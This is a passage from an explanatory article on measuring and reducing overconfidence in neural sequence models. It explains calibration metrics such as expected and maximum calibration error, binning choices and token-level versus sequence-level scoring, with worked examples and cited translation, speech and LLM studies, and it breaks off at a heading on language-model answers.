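# Overconfidence in neural sequence models: measuring calibration error and reducing it with smoothing and distillation

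## What it means for a sequence model to be overconfident

A sequence model is a neural network that produces its output one token at a time, where a token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Translation systems, speech recognisers and large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) all work this way. At every step, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A translation agency may use these probabilities to send only the doubtful sentences to a human reviewer, and the software that assembles the output uses them to choose between candidate sentences. A model is overconfident when its probabilities are higher than the rate at which its predictions are correct. For example, of the tokens it predicts with probability 0.9, only 75 in 100 might be correct.

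### From logits to probabilities

Write x for the input (a source sentence, a recording, a prompt) and w₁, …, wₙ for the output tokens. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole output into one factor per token:

P(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | w₁, x) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, x)

The split is exact, and each factor depends on the input and all earlier tokens. The output ends with a special end-of-sequence token, which the model predicts like any other. A product of many numbers below 1 soon becomes tiny, so in practice programs add their logarithms instead, as Xiao and Zhu (2025) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models*.

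The network's last layer does not produce probabilities directly. It gives each of the K tokens in the vocabulary a logit, a raw score zᵢ that can be any real number, and the softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only the differences between logits count. A token whose logit is one higher than another's gets e ≈ 2.72 times its probability, wherever the two stand on the scale. Dividing every logit by a temperature T before the softmax therefore stretches or shrinks those differences:

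pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Take a system that is translating the French sentence "La maison est grande" and has so far produced "The house is". Suppose its vocabulary held only four candidates for the next token:

| Candidate | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | at T = 2 | at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | 3 | 0.644 | 0.455 | 0.865 |
| large | 2 | 0.237 | 0.276 | 0.117 |
| great | 1 | 0.087 | 0.167 | 0.016 |
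| tall | 0 | 0.032 | 0.102 | 0.002 |

"Big" is 2.7 times as probable as "large" at T = 1, 1.6 times at T = 2, and more than seven times at T = 0.5. As T grows, the probabilities of all four candidates approach 0.25, and as T approaches zero, the probability of "big" approaches 1. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the candidates, so it is a convenient way to alter a model's confidence without changing its first choice at each step.

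### Training on one right token

During training the model sees, at each position, the token that a human translator or writer actually used. The target is "one-hot": yᵢ is 1 for that token and 0 for every other. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which with a one-hot target reduces to minus the log of the probability on the right token c:

L = −Σᵢ yᵢ log pᵢ = −log p_c

If the translator wrote "big", the loss in the example at T = 1 is −log 0.644 = 0.44 (in natural logarithms). If the translator wrote "large", a perfectly good translation, it is 1.44. Substituting the softmax gives L = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and differentiating with respect to any logit leaves something very simple:

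∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the gradient for each logit as the difference between the probability the model assigned and what actually happened. With "big" as the right token, the four gradients are −0.356, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the logit for "big" goes up and the others go down, each in proportion to its token's probability. (*Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models* (Chorowski and Jaitly, 2016) gives the derivative with the opposite sign, yᵢ − pᵢ, which is the direction in which training pushes the logit.) The push weakens as p_c, the probability of the right token, nears 1, but it never reaches zero, so the model can always lower its loss on any one example by becoming more confident.

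Over many examples, the pushes from individual examples partly cancel. If translators choose "big" in 60 percent of such contexts and "large" in 40 percent, the average gradient is zero exactly when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result behind this example, that the expected loss is minimized only when the model's probabilities equal the true conditional ones. Cross-entropy is therefore a sound objective in principle, and overconfidence must have another cause, such as overfitting to a finite training set.

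Sequence models are usually trained with teacher forcing, in which the training program feeds the model the true preceding tokens at each step rather than the model's own predictions. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces the term to Williams and Zipser in 1989. A model can also be trained on its own predictions, but *Flipped Classroom* (2022), a paper on forecasting time series, explains that these are poor early in training and that their errors accumulate from step to step, which slows learning.

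In use, the model has no true tokens to work from, so it continues from its own earlier output, which is called free-running generation. One wrong token can then lead to more, because every later step conditions on it. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and they have disagreed about how much harm it does. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports a mathematical argument and experiments in which errors accumulated in models trained with teacher forcing. A calibration figure measured under teacher forcing describes a model whose history is always correct, which will not be the case once the model is deployed.

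### Choosing an output and scoring it

The model supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoder, turns them into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which is fast but can miss the most probable sequence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with a toy vocabulary of "yes", "ok" and an end token. "Yes" has probability 0.5 as the first word and "ok" has 0.4, so greedy decoding starts with "yes". But the best continuation of "yes" has probability 0.4, which gives that sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, while "ok ok" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

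Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial outputs at each step. With a beam width of k, it extends each of the k partial outputs by every token in the vocabulary, scores the k × K results by their total log-probability, and keeps the best k. It sets an output aside as complete when the end token appears. In the toy case, a width of 2 is enough to keep "ok" as a candidate and find the better sequence. Longer outputs tend to score lower because their probabilities have more factors below 1, so many systems divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. Beam search can still miss the best output, since it may discard the right beginning early on.

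Translation systems generally use beam widths of 5 to 10, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Gachot, Allgeuer and colleagues (2026) surveyed decoding methods in *A Generalized Formalism of Auto-Regressive Decoding for Speech Processing* and found that beam search is the expected method in speech recognition and the reference method in machine translation, but is mostly a baseline in benchmarks of LLM generation. Sampling is now more common for open-ended LLM text. The decoder draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, often after adjusting the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens.

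Some measures of quality will recur:

- BLEU scores a translation by how many of its words and short word sequences (up to four words) also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for being too short. Higher is better.
- Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct one. Lower is better.
- Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token on a given text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even choice among ten tokens, and lower is better.

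BLEU and word error rate depend only on the output text, so a system can score well on either even if its probabilities are badly wrong. Perplexity does depend on the probabilities, but a model can lower it either by better distinguishing likely tokens from unlikely ones or by being better calibrated, and the score does not separate the two effects.

### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Call the most probable token at a step the model's prediction. Its probability is the model's confidence, so in the translation example the prediction is "big" and the confidence 0.644. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

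P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. The model is overconfident at that level if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are. The same model can be overconfident at confidences near 1 and underconfident at lower confidences. When people call a whole model overconfident, they usually mean that its average confidence exceeds its accuracy.

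Overconfidence is a property of a group of predictions. One wrong token with confidence 0.99 doesn't prove that a model is overconfident, because even a well-calibrated model should get about one in a hundred such predictions wrong. Calibration also can't be checked exactly on a finite test set, since confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share the same value. Researchers usually group predictions of similar confidence instead and measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across the groups, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest.

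A stricter definition covers every token, not only the one the model ranks first. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, require that among all tokens to which the model gives probability β, a fraction β should be correct. By that standard, "large", at 0.237, should be the reference word in about 24 percent of comparable cases. The stricter definition matters because beam search also uses lower-ranked tokens.

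Calibration and accuracy are different properties. A model that gives 0.25 to every option of a four-option question is perfectly calibrated, because it is right a quarter of the time, but it is useless. If a model is right on 90 percent of questions with a confidence of 0.99 on each, it is overconfident but still very useful. Guo and colleagues found a similar contrast between two real image classifiers. On the same set of pictures, LeNet, an old five-layer design, had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had a confidence well above its accuracy.

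Language models can also become more accurate while becoming worse calibrated. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared two versions of each of six open models: the base version, trained only to predict text, and the version its developers had trained further to follow instructions. On multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, every instruction-tuned model was more accurate than its base version and worse calibrated. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 49 to 58 percent once the model was tuned and prompted in chat format, and ECE, computed over all four answer options, rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Across the six models, instruction tuning alone added an average of 3.7 percentage points to accuracy and 0.13 to ECE.

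A model's calibration can improve or worsen as its accuracy rises. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, had models predict how readers of a Luxembourgish news site would rate comments. Going from 3 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy but worsened calibration. Training on the task improved both, raising accuracy from 0.536 to 0.758 and lowering ECE from 0.2 to 0.006. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to calibration, which has to be measured separately.

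### What overconfidence does to a sequence

Calibrated confidence is useful mainly for showing which predictions need a second look, whether the model is labelling a picture or generating text. Kumar and Sarawagi measured six published translation models under teacher forcing and found five overconfident and one slightly underconfident. In an English–Vietnamese model, the tokens in the highest confidence group had an average confidence of 0.98 but an accuracy of 0.82. A reviewer who trusted that confidence would expect 2 errors in 100 such tokens but find 18. Kumar and Sarawagi also did an initial check of a separate English–French model and found it well calibrated.

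A calibration error that seems tolerable at each token can make the probability of a whole sequence almost meaningless, because the chain rule multiplies the token probabilities. Suppose a model produces a 20-token translation with confidence 0.98 at every step, but each token has only an 82 percent chance of being correct when the earlier tokens are correct. The model assigns the whole output a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, while the true chance that all 20 tokens match the reference is 0.82²⁰, or about 0.02.

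Multiplying overconfident token probabilities can also change which sentence the model outputs. A uniform change in temperature doesn't affect greedy decoding, because the most probable token at each step stays the same. But beam search compares products of probabilities from different steps, so a token with an inflated probability can rank its candidate above a better one. Kumar and Sarawagi argue that wider beams make this more likely because they admit more prefixes with inflated scores, which they offer as an explanation for why BLEU often falls as the beam widens.

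Chorowski and Jaitly had two related problems with their speech recognition network. It put so much probability on its first choice that beam search had few real alternatives to explore, such as a character that would spell a similar-sounding word. When they added a separate language model's score to the search, any departure from the network's top-scoring transcript changed the network's own score so drastically that the two scores were hard to balance.

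An LLM that samples its text doesn't use beam search, but its probabilities still affect the output. If a plausible alternative should have a probability of 0.3 and the model assigns it 0.05, it will appear in one sample out of twenty instead of six.

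## How to compute expected and maximum calibration error

The simplest predictions to score are a model's top next tokens under teacher forcing. Each has a confidence, and the reference text settles whether it is right. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model over text held back from training. At each position, record the confidence and whether the top token matches the reference (1 or 0).
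2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins, and put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence.
3. For each bin, compute the mean confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of 1s.
4. Take the gap between the two in each bin. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the ECE. The largest gap is the MCE.

In the earlier translation example, if the translator wrote "large", the program records 0.644, the probability the model gave to "big", and a 0 to mark the prediction as wrong. It should not record 0.237, the probability of "large". The training loss uses that number, so a program that reuses the loss code can easily collect it by mistake. The program must also skip padding, the filler tokens that make the sentences in a batch equal in length.

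### The formulas

Let a(p) be the true accuracy of all the predictions a model would ever make with confidence p. The two errors are then

ECE = E[ |a(p) − p| ]

MCE = max over p of |a(p) − p|

where E is the average over the confidences the model actually produces. These are the population values. The binned versions estimate them from N predictions, of which nₘ fall into bin m:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

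MCE = maxₘ |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here acc(m) is the accuracy in bin m and conf(m) is the mean confidence in that bin. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, with bin m running from (m − 1)/M up to and including m/M. They show that the binned ECE approximates the population average when there are many predictions and the bins are narrow.

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced both measures in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), using ten bins, for models that predict one of two outcomes. Later papers usually credit the version in their 2015 conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. Their formulas compare the mean predicted probability of one chosen outcome, such as rain, with how often it occurs. Guo and colleagues applied the measures to models with many classes by scoring only the top prediction, and used ECE with 15 bins as their main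 measure. A 10 percent chance of rain counts as 0.1 in the original version, but as a prediction of "no rain" with confidence 0.9 in Guo and colleagues' version.

The later version became widely used. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) criticise ECE at length in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, but they already describe it as the default choice in research and industry.

### A worked example

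Suppose a model has predicted 1,000 tokens, and the program has put them into five bins of equal width:

| Confidence range | Tokens | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence − accuracy | Gap × share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50 | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.0025 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.44 | +0.06 | +0.0090 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.0200 |
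| 0.8 to 1 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 | +0.0500 |

Summing the absolute values in the last column gives an ECE of 0.0815, so confidence and accuracy differ by about 8 percentage points on average. The MCE is 0.10, which is the gap in each of the top two bins. More than half of the ECE comes from the top bin because it contains half of the tokens.

A reliability diagram plots the same table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A model is overconfident where its points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. Here the first point, at (0.15, 0.20), lies slightly above the diagonal, the second lies on it, and the other three lie below. The ECE is the weighted average of the points' vertical distances to the diagonal, and the MCE is the largest of those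 distances.

The diagram shows where on the confidence scale a model is miscalibrated, which a single number can't show. But as Guo and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so a bin of 50 tokens looks as important as a bin of 500. A histogram of the confidences, drawn above the diagram on the same horizontal axis, shows these counts.

The MCE also ignores the bin counts. If the lowest bin held only five tokens and three of them were right, its gap of 0.45 would become the MCE, while the ECE would rise only from 0.0815 to 0.085. The two can differ widely in practice. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.44 percent and an MCE of 19.36 percent for a network that reads house numbers in street photographs. They recommend the MCE for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters most, but warn that it is very sensitive to the binning and less suitable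 for small test sets.

### The signed gap

ECE counts a gap of 0.10 the same way whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. The remedies are opposite, though: raising the temperature helps an overconfident model and makes an underconfident one worse. Anyone reporting an ECE should therefore also report the signed gap, which keeps the signs when adding up the bins:

signed gap = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × (conf(m) − acc(m))

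In the example it is 0.0765, and the positive sign means that the model is overconfident overall. Binning does not affect this number because the bin counts cancel, leaving the mean confidence over all tokens (0.7275) minus the overall accuracy (0.651). It can therefore be computed in one line of code.

The signed gap can't replace ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a model is right 80 percent of the time at confidence 0.2 and 20 percent of the time at confidence 0.8, with equally many predictions at each, its signed gap is zero but its ECE is 0.60. *Overconfidence is Key* (2024) shows two reliability diagrams that both have a signed gap of zero, although one has an ECE of 0 and the other an ECE of 0.60.

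The signed gap is never larger in size than the ECE, and it equals the ECE when no bin is underconfident. Half their sum is the overconfident part of the ECE, and half their difference is the underconfident part. In the example these are 0.079 and 0.0025, so nearly all of the error is overconfidence. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that the population error splits exactly into two such parts, and they estimate each part without bins.

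Such a lopsided split seems common. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) report both the signed error and the ECE, although the two were usually very close in size because most of their image and text models were either overconfident on nearly all predictions or underconfident on nearly all of them.

The sign convention varies between papers. Seligmann and colleagues subtract confidence from accuracy, so an overconfident model gets a negative score. *Overconfidence is Key* does the same for its "net calibration error", as does *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) for its "expected signed calibration error".

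### How many bins, and where to put them

With a single bin, the ECE is the absolute value of the signed gap. Splitting a bin never lowers the ECE and can raise it, because errors that cancelled within the old bin may now count separately. Merging the three lowest bins of the example would lower the ECE from 0.0815 to 0.0765, because the underconfidence in the lowest bin would offset some of the overconfidence in the third.

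Nixon and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a model makes 450 predictions with confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with confidence 0.58, all correct. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 predictions fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the mean confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE rises to 0.465.

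With more bins, each bin holds fewer predictions, so its measured accuracy is noisier. Most studies use between 10 and 20 bins. An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of bins, and a fair comparison of two models uses the same binning for both.

Equal-width bins have another drawback for sequence models, whose confidences are often close to 1. Most tokens may then fall into a single bin, which groups confidences of 0.91 and 0.999 together even though the difference between them compounds over a whole output.

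The alternative is equal-count binning, also called adaptive or equal-mass binning. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, sort the predictions by confidence, cut the sorted list into groups of a fixed size β, and merge a short last group into the one before it. This makes the bins narrower where predictions are denser. If the 1,000 tokens in the example were split into five bins of 200, the range from 0.8 to 1 would get two and a half bins instead of one.

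Equal counts also keep the noise in every bin under control. The standard error of a bin's accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/β), which is at most 0.5/√β. Nguyen and O'Connor used bins of 5,000, for which the limit is 0.007. The same formula applied to the lowest bin of the example, with its 50 tokens, gives a standard error of 0.057. The gap there was only 0.05, so it is no real evidence that the model is underconfident at low confidence. In the top bin the standard error is 0.016, and the gap of 0.10 is far too large to be chance. (The formula treats tokens as independent. Neighbouring tokens in a sentence aren't, so the true errors are probably somewhat larger.)

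The evidence favours equal-count bins. Nixon and colleagues ranked several methods of correcting an image classifier's probabilities, using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins in turn. The rankings depended less on the number of bins when the bins were equal-count, with an average correlation between rankings of 0.59, compared with 0.37 for equal-width bins. Berta and colleagues tested estimators on two-outcome tasks with known calibration error. Their own, much more elaborate estimator significantly outperformed an ECE with 15 equal-width bins but was statistically tied with an ECE with 15 equal-count bins.

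Where predictions are sparse, an equal-count bin may cover such a wide range of confidence that overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within it, as Nixon and colleagues acknowledge.

### Absolute or squared gaps

ECE averages the absolute gaps. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap, takes the weighted average and then the square root:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₘ (nₘ/N) × (acc(m) − conf(m))² )

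Squaring gives more weight to large gaps. In the five-bin example the RMS error is 0.088, only a little above the ECE, because the gaps are similar in size. The two measures differ more when the error is concentrated in a small share of tokens. A model that is off by 0.08 on every token has an ECE and an RMS error of 0.08. If it is instead perfectly calibrated on 90 percent of its tokens and off by 0.8 on the rest, its ECE is still 0.08, but its RMS error is 0.25.

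Some papers leave out the square root, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) does when it analyses the "squared calibration error". The example would then score 0.0077, which looks excellent beside the same model's ECE of 0.0815.

Nixon and colleagues recommend squared gaps, but their results are mixed. On two image datasets, measures based on squared gaps agreed with one another about which models were best calibrated more than measures based on absolute gaps did, but on a third dataset they agreed less. The rankings from squared gaps also depended more on the number of bins. Absolute gaps are easier to interpret, since an ECE of 0.08 is an average error of 8 percentage points. The RMS error is most useful as a second figure, for checking whether a modest average includes a few severe gaps.

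### The top token or every class

The calculations so far pool all top predictions, regardless of the predicted token. If a model is overconfident about names and underconfident about punctuation, the two errors could cancel within a bin. Computing the error separately for each predicted class prevents this.

Nixon and colleagues corrected an image classifier with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin on separate data. The correction was designed to reduce the ECE pooled across classes, which fell from 0.067 to 0.015 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The error computed class by class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

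Their two new measures go further and score the probability of every class at every position, including the classes that the model didn't rank first. For the token "large", the program would collect the probability of "large" at all N positions, put these probabilities into bins, and check how often the reference token really was "large". Static calibration error (SCE) does this with equal-width bins for each of the K classes and averages the results:

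SCE = (1/K) Σₖ Σ_b (n_bk/N) × |acc(b,k) − conf(b,k)|

Here n_bk is the number of positions at which the probability of class k falls into bin b, conf(b,k) is the mean of those probabilities, and acc(b,k) is the share of those positions where k was the right answer. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses R equal-count bins per class instead, so every bin has the same weight:

ACE = (1/(K × R)) Σₖ Σᵣ |acc(r,k) − conf(r,k)|

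Both work well when there are only a few classes. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) reports them alongside ECE and RMS error for LLMs answering multiple-choice questions.

Static calibration error (SCE) is almost impossible to interpret when computed over a full vocabulary, because it is divided by the vocabulary size K. The weighted gaps for one token add up to at most its average predicted probability plus its actual frequency. Each of those quantities sums to 1 over the vocabulary, so SCE can't exceed 2/K. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this limit is 0.00004, so even a terribly calibrated model would appear to have almost no error. SCE values also aren't comparable between models with different vocabularies.

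Nearly all the probabilities are close to zero, so almost every equal-count bin is filled with tokens that the model has practically ruled out. Nixon and colleagues suggest counting only probabilities above a threshold such as 0.01. At most 99 tokens can pass that threshold at any one position, and plausible alternatives such as "large" at 0.237 still count toward the score.

The name ACE is also ambiguous, since equal-count bins can be used to score either the top prediction alone or every class. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls the first version aECE and the second aSCE.

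## Choosing which predictions to score: tokens, whole outputs or answers

ECE can be calculated for any list of predictions, as long as each has a confidence and is marked right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that all the standard calibration measures need only these two inputs. With a sequence model, the evaluator has to choose both. A prediction can be a single token, a whole sentence or the answer contained in a paragraph of text, and what counts as right changes with it, so a sequence model has no single calibration error.

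Whether a model appears overconfident can depend on which predictions are scored. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Selective Label Smoothing for Calibrating Sequence Recognition Model*, tested a Mandarin speech recogniser that had a word error rate of 5.75 percent, but only 62 percent of its transcripts matched the reference completely. A confidence of 0.94 would be about right for a typical word but far too high for a typical sentence.

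### The top token, given the true history

Scoring the top token under teacher forcing, as in the previous section, takes the least compute. It requires one pass over the reference text, and a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the next reference token.

This rule can count synonyms as errors without distorting calibration, because the model's probability is a forecast of what the translator wrote. In the earlier case where 60 percent of translators write "big", a model that gives that word a probability of 0.6 will be wrong 40 percent of the time, as its confidence implies. One reference per sentence is therefore enough, provided there are many sentences.

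The drawbacks are that the history is always correct and that the lower-ranked tokens don't count at all.

### The whole next-token distribution

Kumar and Sarawagi's stricter definition of calibration covers the lower-ranked tokens too. To measure it, they use a weighted ECE that takes in every token in the vocabulary at each of N positions:

weighted ECE = (1/N) Σ_b | Σ p × (y − p) |

The inner sum runs over all positions and all tokens whose probability p falls into bin b, and y is 1 for the reference token and 0 for any other. Kumar and Sarawagi describe this as the ordinary ECE of a system that samples its next token from its own probabilities. The weight p is how often such a system would pick the token. Tokens with probabilities near zero hardly count, so, unlike the static calibration error, the score doesn't shrink towards zero as the vocabulary grows.

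Suppose a model always gives "big", "large" and "great" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while translators choose them 50, 10 and 40 percent of the time. The top token is perfectly calibrated, so the ordinary ECE is zero. With the three probabilities in separate bins, the weighted ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15.

Kumar and Sarawagi's own example of how weighted ECE differs from ordinary ECE contains an arithmetic error. It compares two predictions over three tokens, [0.4, 0.1, 0.5] and [0, 0.5, 0.5], where the first token is correct. The ordinary ECE is 0.50 for both, since the model wrongly predicts the third token each time. They give the weighted ECE as 0.42 for the first and 0.50 for the second. But the terms for the first are 0.24, 0.01 and 0.25, which add up to 0.50, so the weighted ECE doesn't distinguish the two predictions either, though the error affects only the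 illustration.

Kumar and Sarawagi call the weighted version simply "ECE", so the scores of 2.9 to 9.8 percent for their six translation models aren't comparable with top-token ECE scores.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a similar measure for LLMs in *Full-ECE*. They also start from a randomly sampled token, but their binned formula leaves out the weight p. For each bin, it compares the total probability the model placed there with how often the right token fell there. The "big", "large" and "great" model scores 0 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Full-ECE can be as high as 2, so it isn't an average error in percentage points.

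Both measures pool all tokens within a bin, which is hard to avoid with a large vocabulary. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu and colleagues found that 30 percent of the vocabulary never occurred and another 41 percent occurred ten times or fewer. When they varied the number of bins from 5 to 500, the class-by-class error of a 2-billion-parameter model had a relative standard deviation of 41 percent, compared with 8 percent for Full-ECE.

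### Tokens in free-running generation

When a model generates its own text, its tokens no longer line up with the reference. If the output leaves out one word, every later token is in the wrong position. In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020) solved this with translation edit rate, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference. The software that computes it labels each generated token as correct, substituted or inserted, and they counted only tokens labelled correct as right.

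On English–German, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 15.83 percentage points in generation and 1.39 under teacher forcing. The paper calls the second figure calibration "in training", but both figures come from validation data and differ in which preceding tokens the model receives. The models were overconfident at many confidence levels but underconfident in their low-confidence predictions, especially on English–Japanese, the pair with the least training data.

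Exposure bias may explain some of the 14-point difference, but the correctness rule changed as well, and here scoring against a single reference can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose half of all translators begin a French sentence with "Ce choix" ("this choice") and half with "Cette élection" ("this election"), and a model reproduces those rates exactly. It gives "Ce" a probability of 0.5 and, after "Ce", gives "choix" a probability of 1. Under teacher forcing its calibration is perfect. When the model writes "Ce choix" unaided, however, half of the references have "Cette élection", so "choix" counts as right only half the time despite its confidence of 1. The ECE over the two tokens is 0.25, even though the model's probabilities are correct.

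*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case in which a valid translation began with "Ce choix" where the reference had "Cette élection". The nouns differ in gender, so other words changed form too, and the translation received a low BLEU score.

How much of Wang and colleagues' gap comes from valid alternatives is unclear. Ott and colleagues collected ten extra human translations for each of 500 sentences, and scoring their English–French output against the closest of the ten raised its average BLEU from 41 to 70. That suggests a large effect. On English–German, though, professional translators preferred the reference to the model's output 80 percent of the time, so many mismatches there were probably real faults. (Wang and colleagues used a newer type of model, which may have made fewer.)

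Beam search also affects the measured calibration error because it favors high-probability outputs, so the model is more confident in generated tokens than in reference tokens. Only 20 percent of the tokens in Ott and colleagues' beam outputs had a probability below 0.7, while the model gave the tokens in the human references much lower probabilities.

Wang and colleagues went on to ask where the miscalibrated tokens occur, using 100,000 sentences they had held back from training:

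- **Frequency.** Tokens outside the 3,000 most common were over-represented among both overconfident and underconfident tokens. On Chinese–English, the common tokens made up 87.6 percent of all tokens but 77.3 percent of the overconfident ones.
- **Position.** Overconfidence was spread evenly over the sentence. Underconfidence was more frequent in the first third, most clearly in Japanese output.
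- **Error type.** Overconfidence went with wrong and superfluous words, underconfidence with omissions. The cosine similarity between overconfidence and mistranslation was 0.39, against 0.21 for underconfidence. For omissions the figures were 0.26 and 0.32, a much smaller difference, and on Chinese–English there was none.

Wang and colleagues classified each token by its confidence bin, so a rare word counts as underconfident if it falls into a bin where tokens in general are underconfident. The analysis shows which tokens land in the badly calibrated bins, but it doesn't compare the confidence of rare words with their accuracy.

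Stories and articles have no reference text that an output should match word for word. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) avoids the need for one by comparing two averages. The first is the model's entropy, which is the average negative log probability it assigns to text it samples itself. The second is its cross-entropy, the same average over human-written text. The two would be equal if the model matched human text perfectly. Too little entropy indicates overconfidence and tends to produce repetitive text, while too much produces incoherent text.

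Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on outputs of up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy was well above cross-entropy, so by this measure the models were underconfident, and the gap widened as the text grew longer. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, and in some of the largest models it fell below the cross-entropy. These results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who studied beam search output. Random sampling, unlike beam search, regularly picks unlikely tokens that lead the model into unfamiliar text. Like the signed gap, however, the entropy check lets opposite errors cancel, and it doesn't show which tokens to distrust.

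### Whole outputs

In speech recognition, a recording usually has one right transcript, so a whole output is easy to judge. Huang and colleagues used the product of the token probabilities as the confidence and counted a transcript as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Their Mandarin recogniser was overconfident, with a sequence-level ECE of 14.89 percent. Training with label smoothing, which limits the confidence of every token, raised the ECE to 42.32 percent. The recogniser had become so underconfident that no transcript reached a confidence of 0.6.

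Slight underconfidence in each token also compounds over a sequence. If every token has a confidence of 0.95 but a 99 percent chance of being correct when all earlier tokens are correct, a 20-token transcript has a confidence of 0.36 but is correct 82 percent of the time.

Many programs correct for length, as in beam search, by reporting the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of their product. The 20-token translation from the first section, with a confidence of 0.98 at every step, scores 0.67 as a product and 0.98 as a geometric mean. Only the product is the model's probability for that output. The geometric mean can work well for ranking outputs, but its definition doesn't make it the probability that an output is right.

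For translation, even the product of the token probabilities is hard to interpret, because the probability is spread over many acceptable translations. Ott and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per sentence from their English–French model, and together these covered only 24.9 percent of the probability. An excellent translation may have a probability of one in a thousand simply because there are many other good ones.

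One way around this is to score a set of outputs. For each sentence, Ott and colleagues took the 200 translations from a wide beam search, added up their probabilities and checked whether the reference was among them. The summed probability closely matched how often the set contained the reference, so sets with a total probability of 0.4, for example, contained it about 40 percent of the time.

The same model still spread its probability too widely. Two independent human translations of a sentence had an average BLEU of 44.5 against each other, while two samples from the model had 28.6. In another experiment, Ott and colleagues showed how both results can hold by training models on data in which some "translations" were copies of the source sentence. When copies were rare in the training data, the models produced too few exact copies but made up the difference with near-copies, which the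 data didn't contain. They therefore gave copies and near-copies the right total probability while giving each exact copy too little.

When partial credit makes more sense than an exact match, calibration can be measured against a quality score instead of a right-or-wrong label. Kumar and Sarawagi checked their models' calibration against the BLEU score of each sentence and found that it improved when they corrected only the token probabilities. However, BLEU can give low scores to valid outputs that are worded differently from the reference, so human ratings are better where they are affordable.

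### Answers of language models

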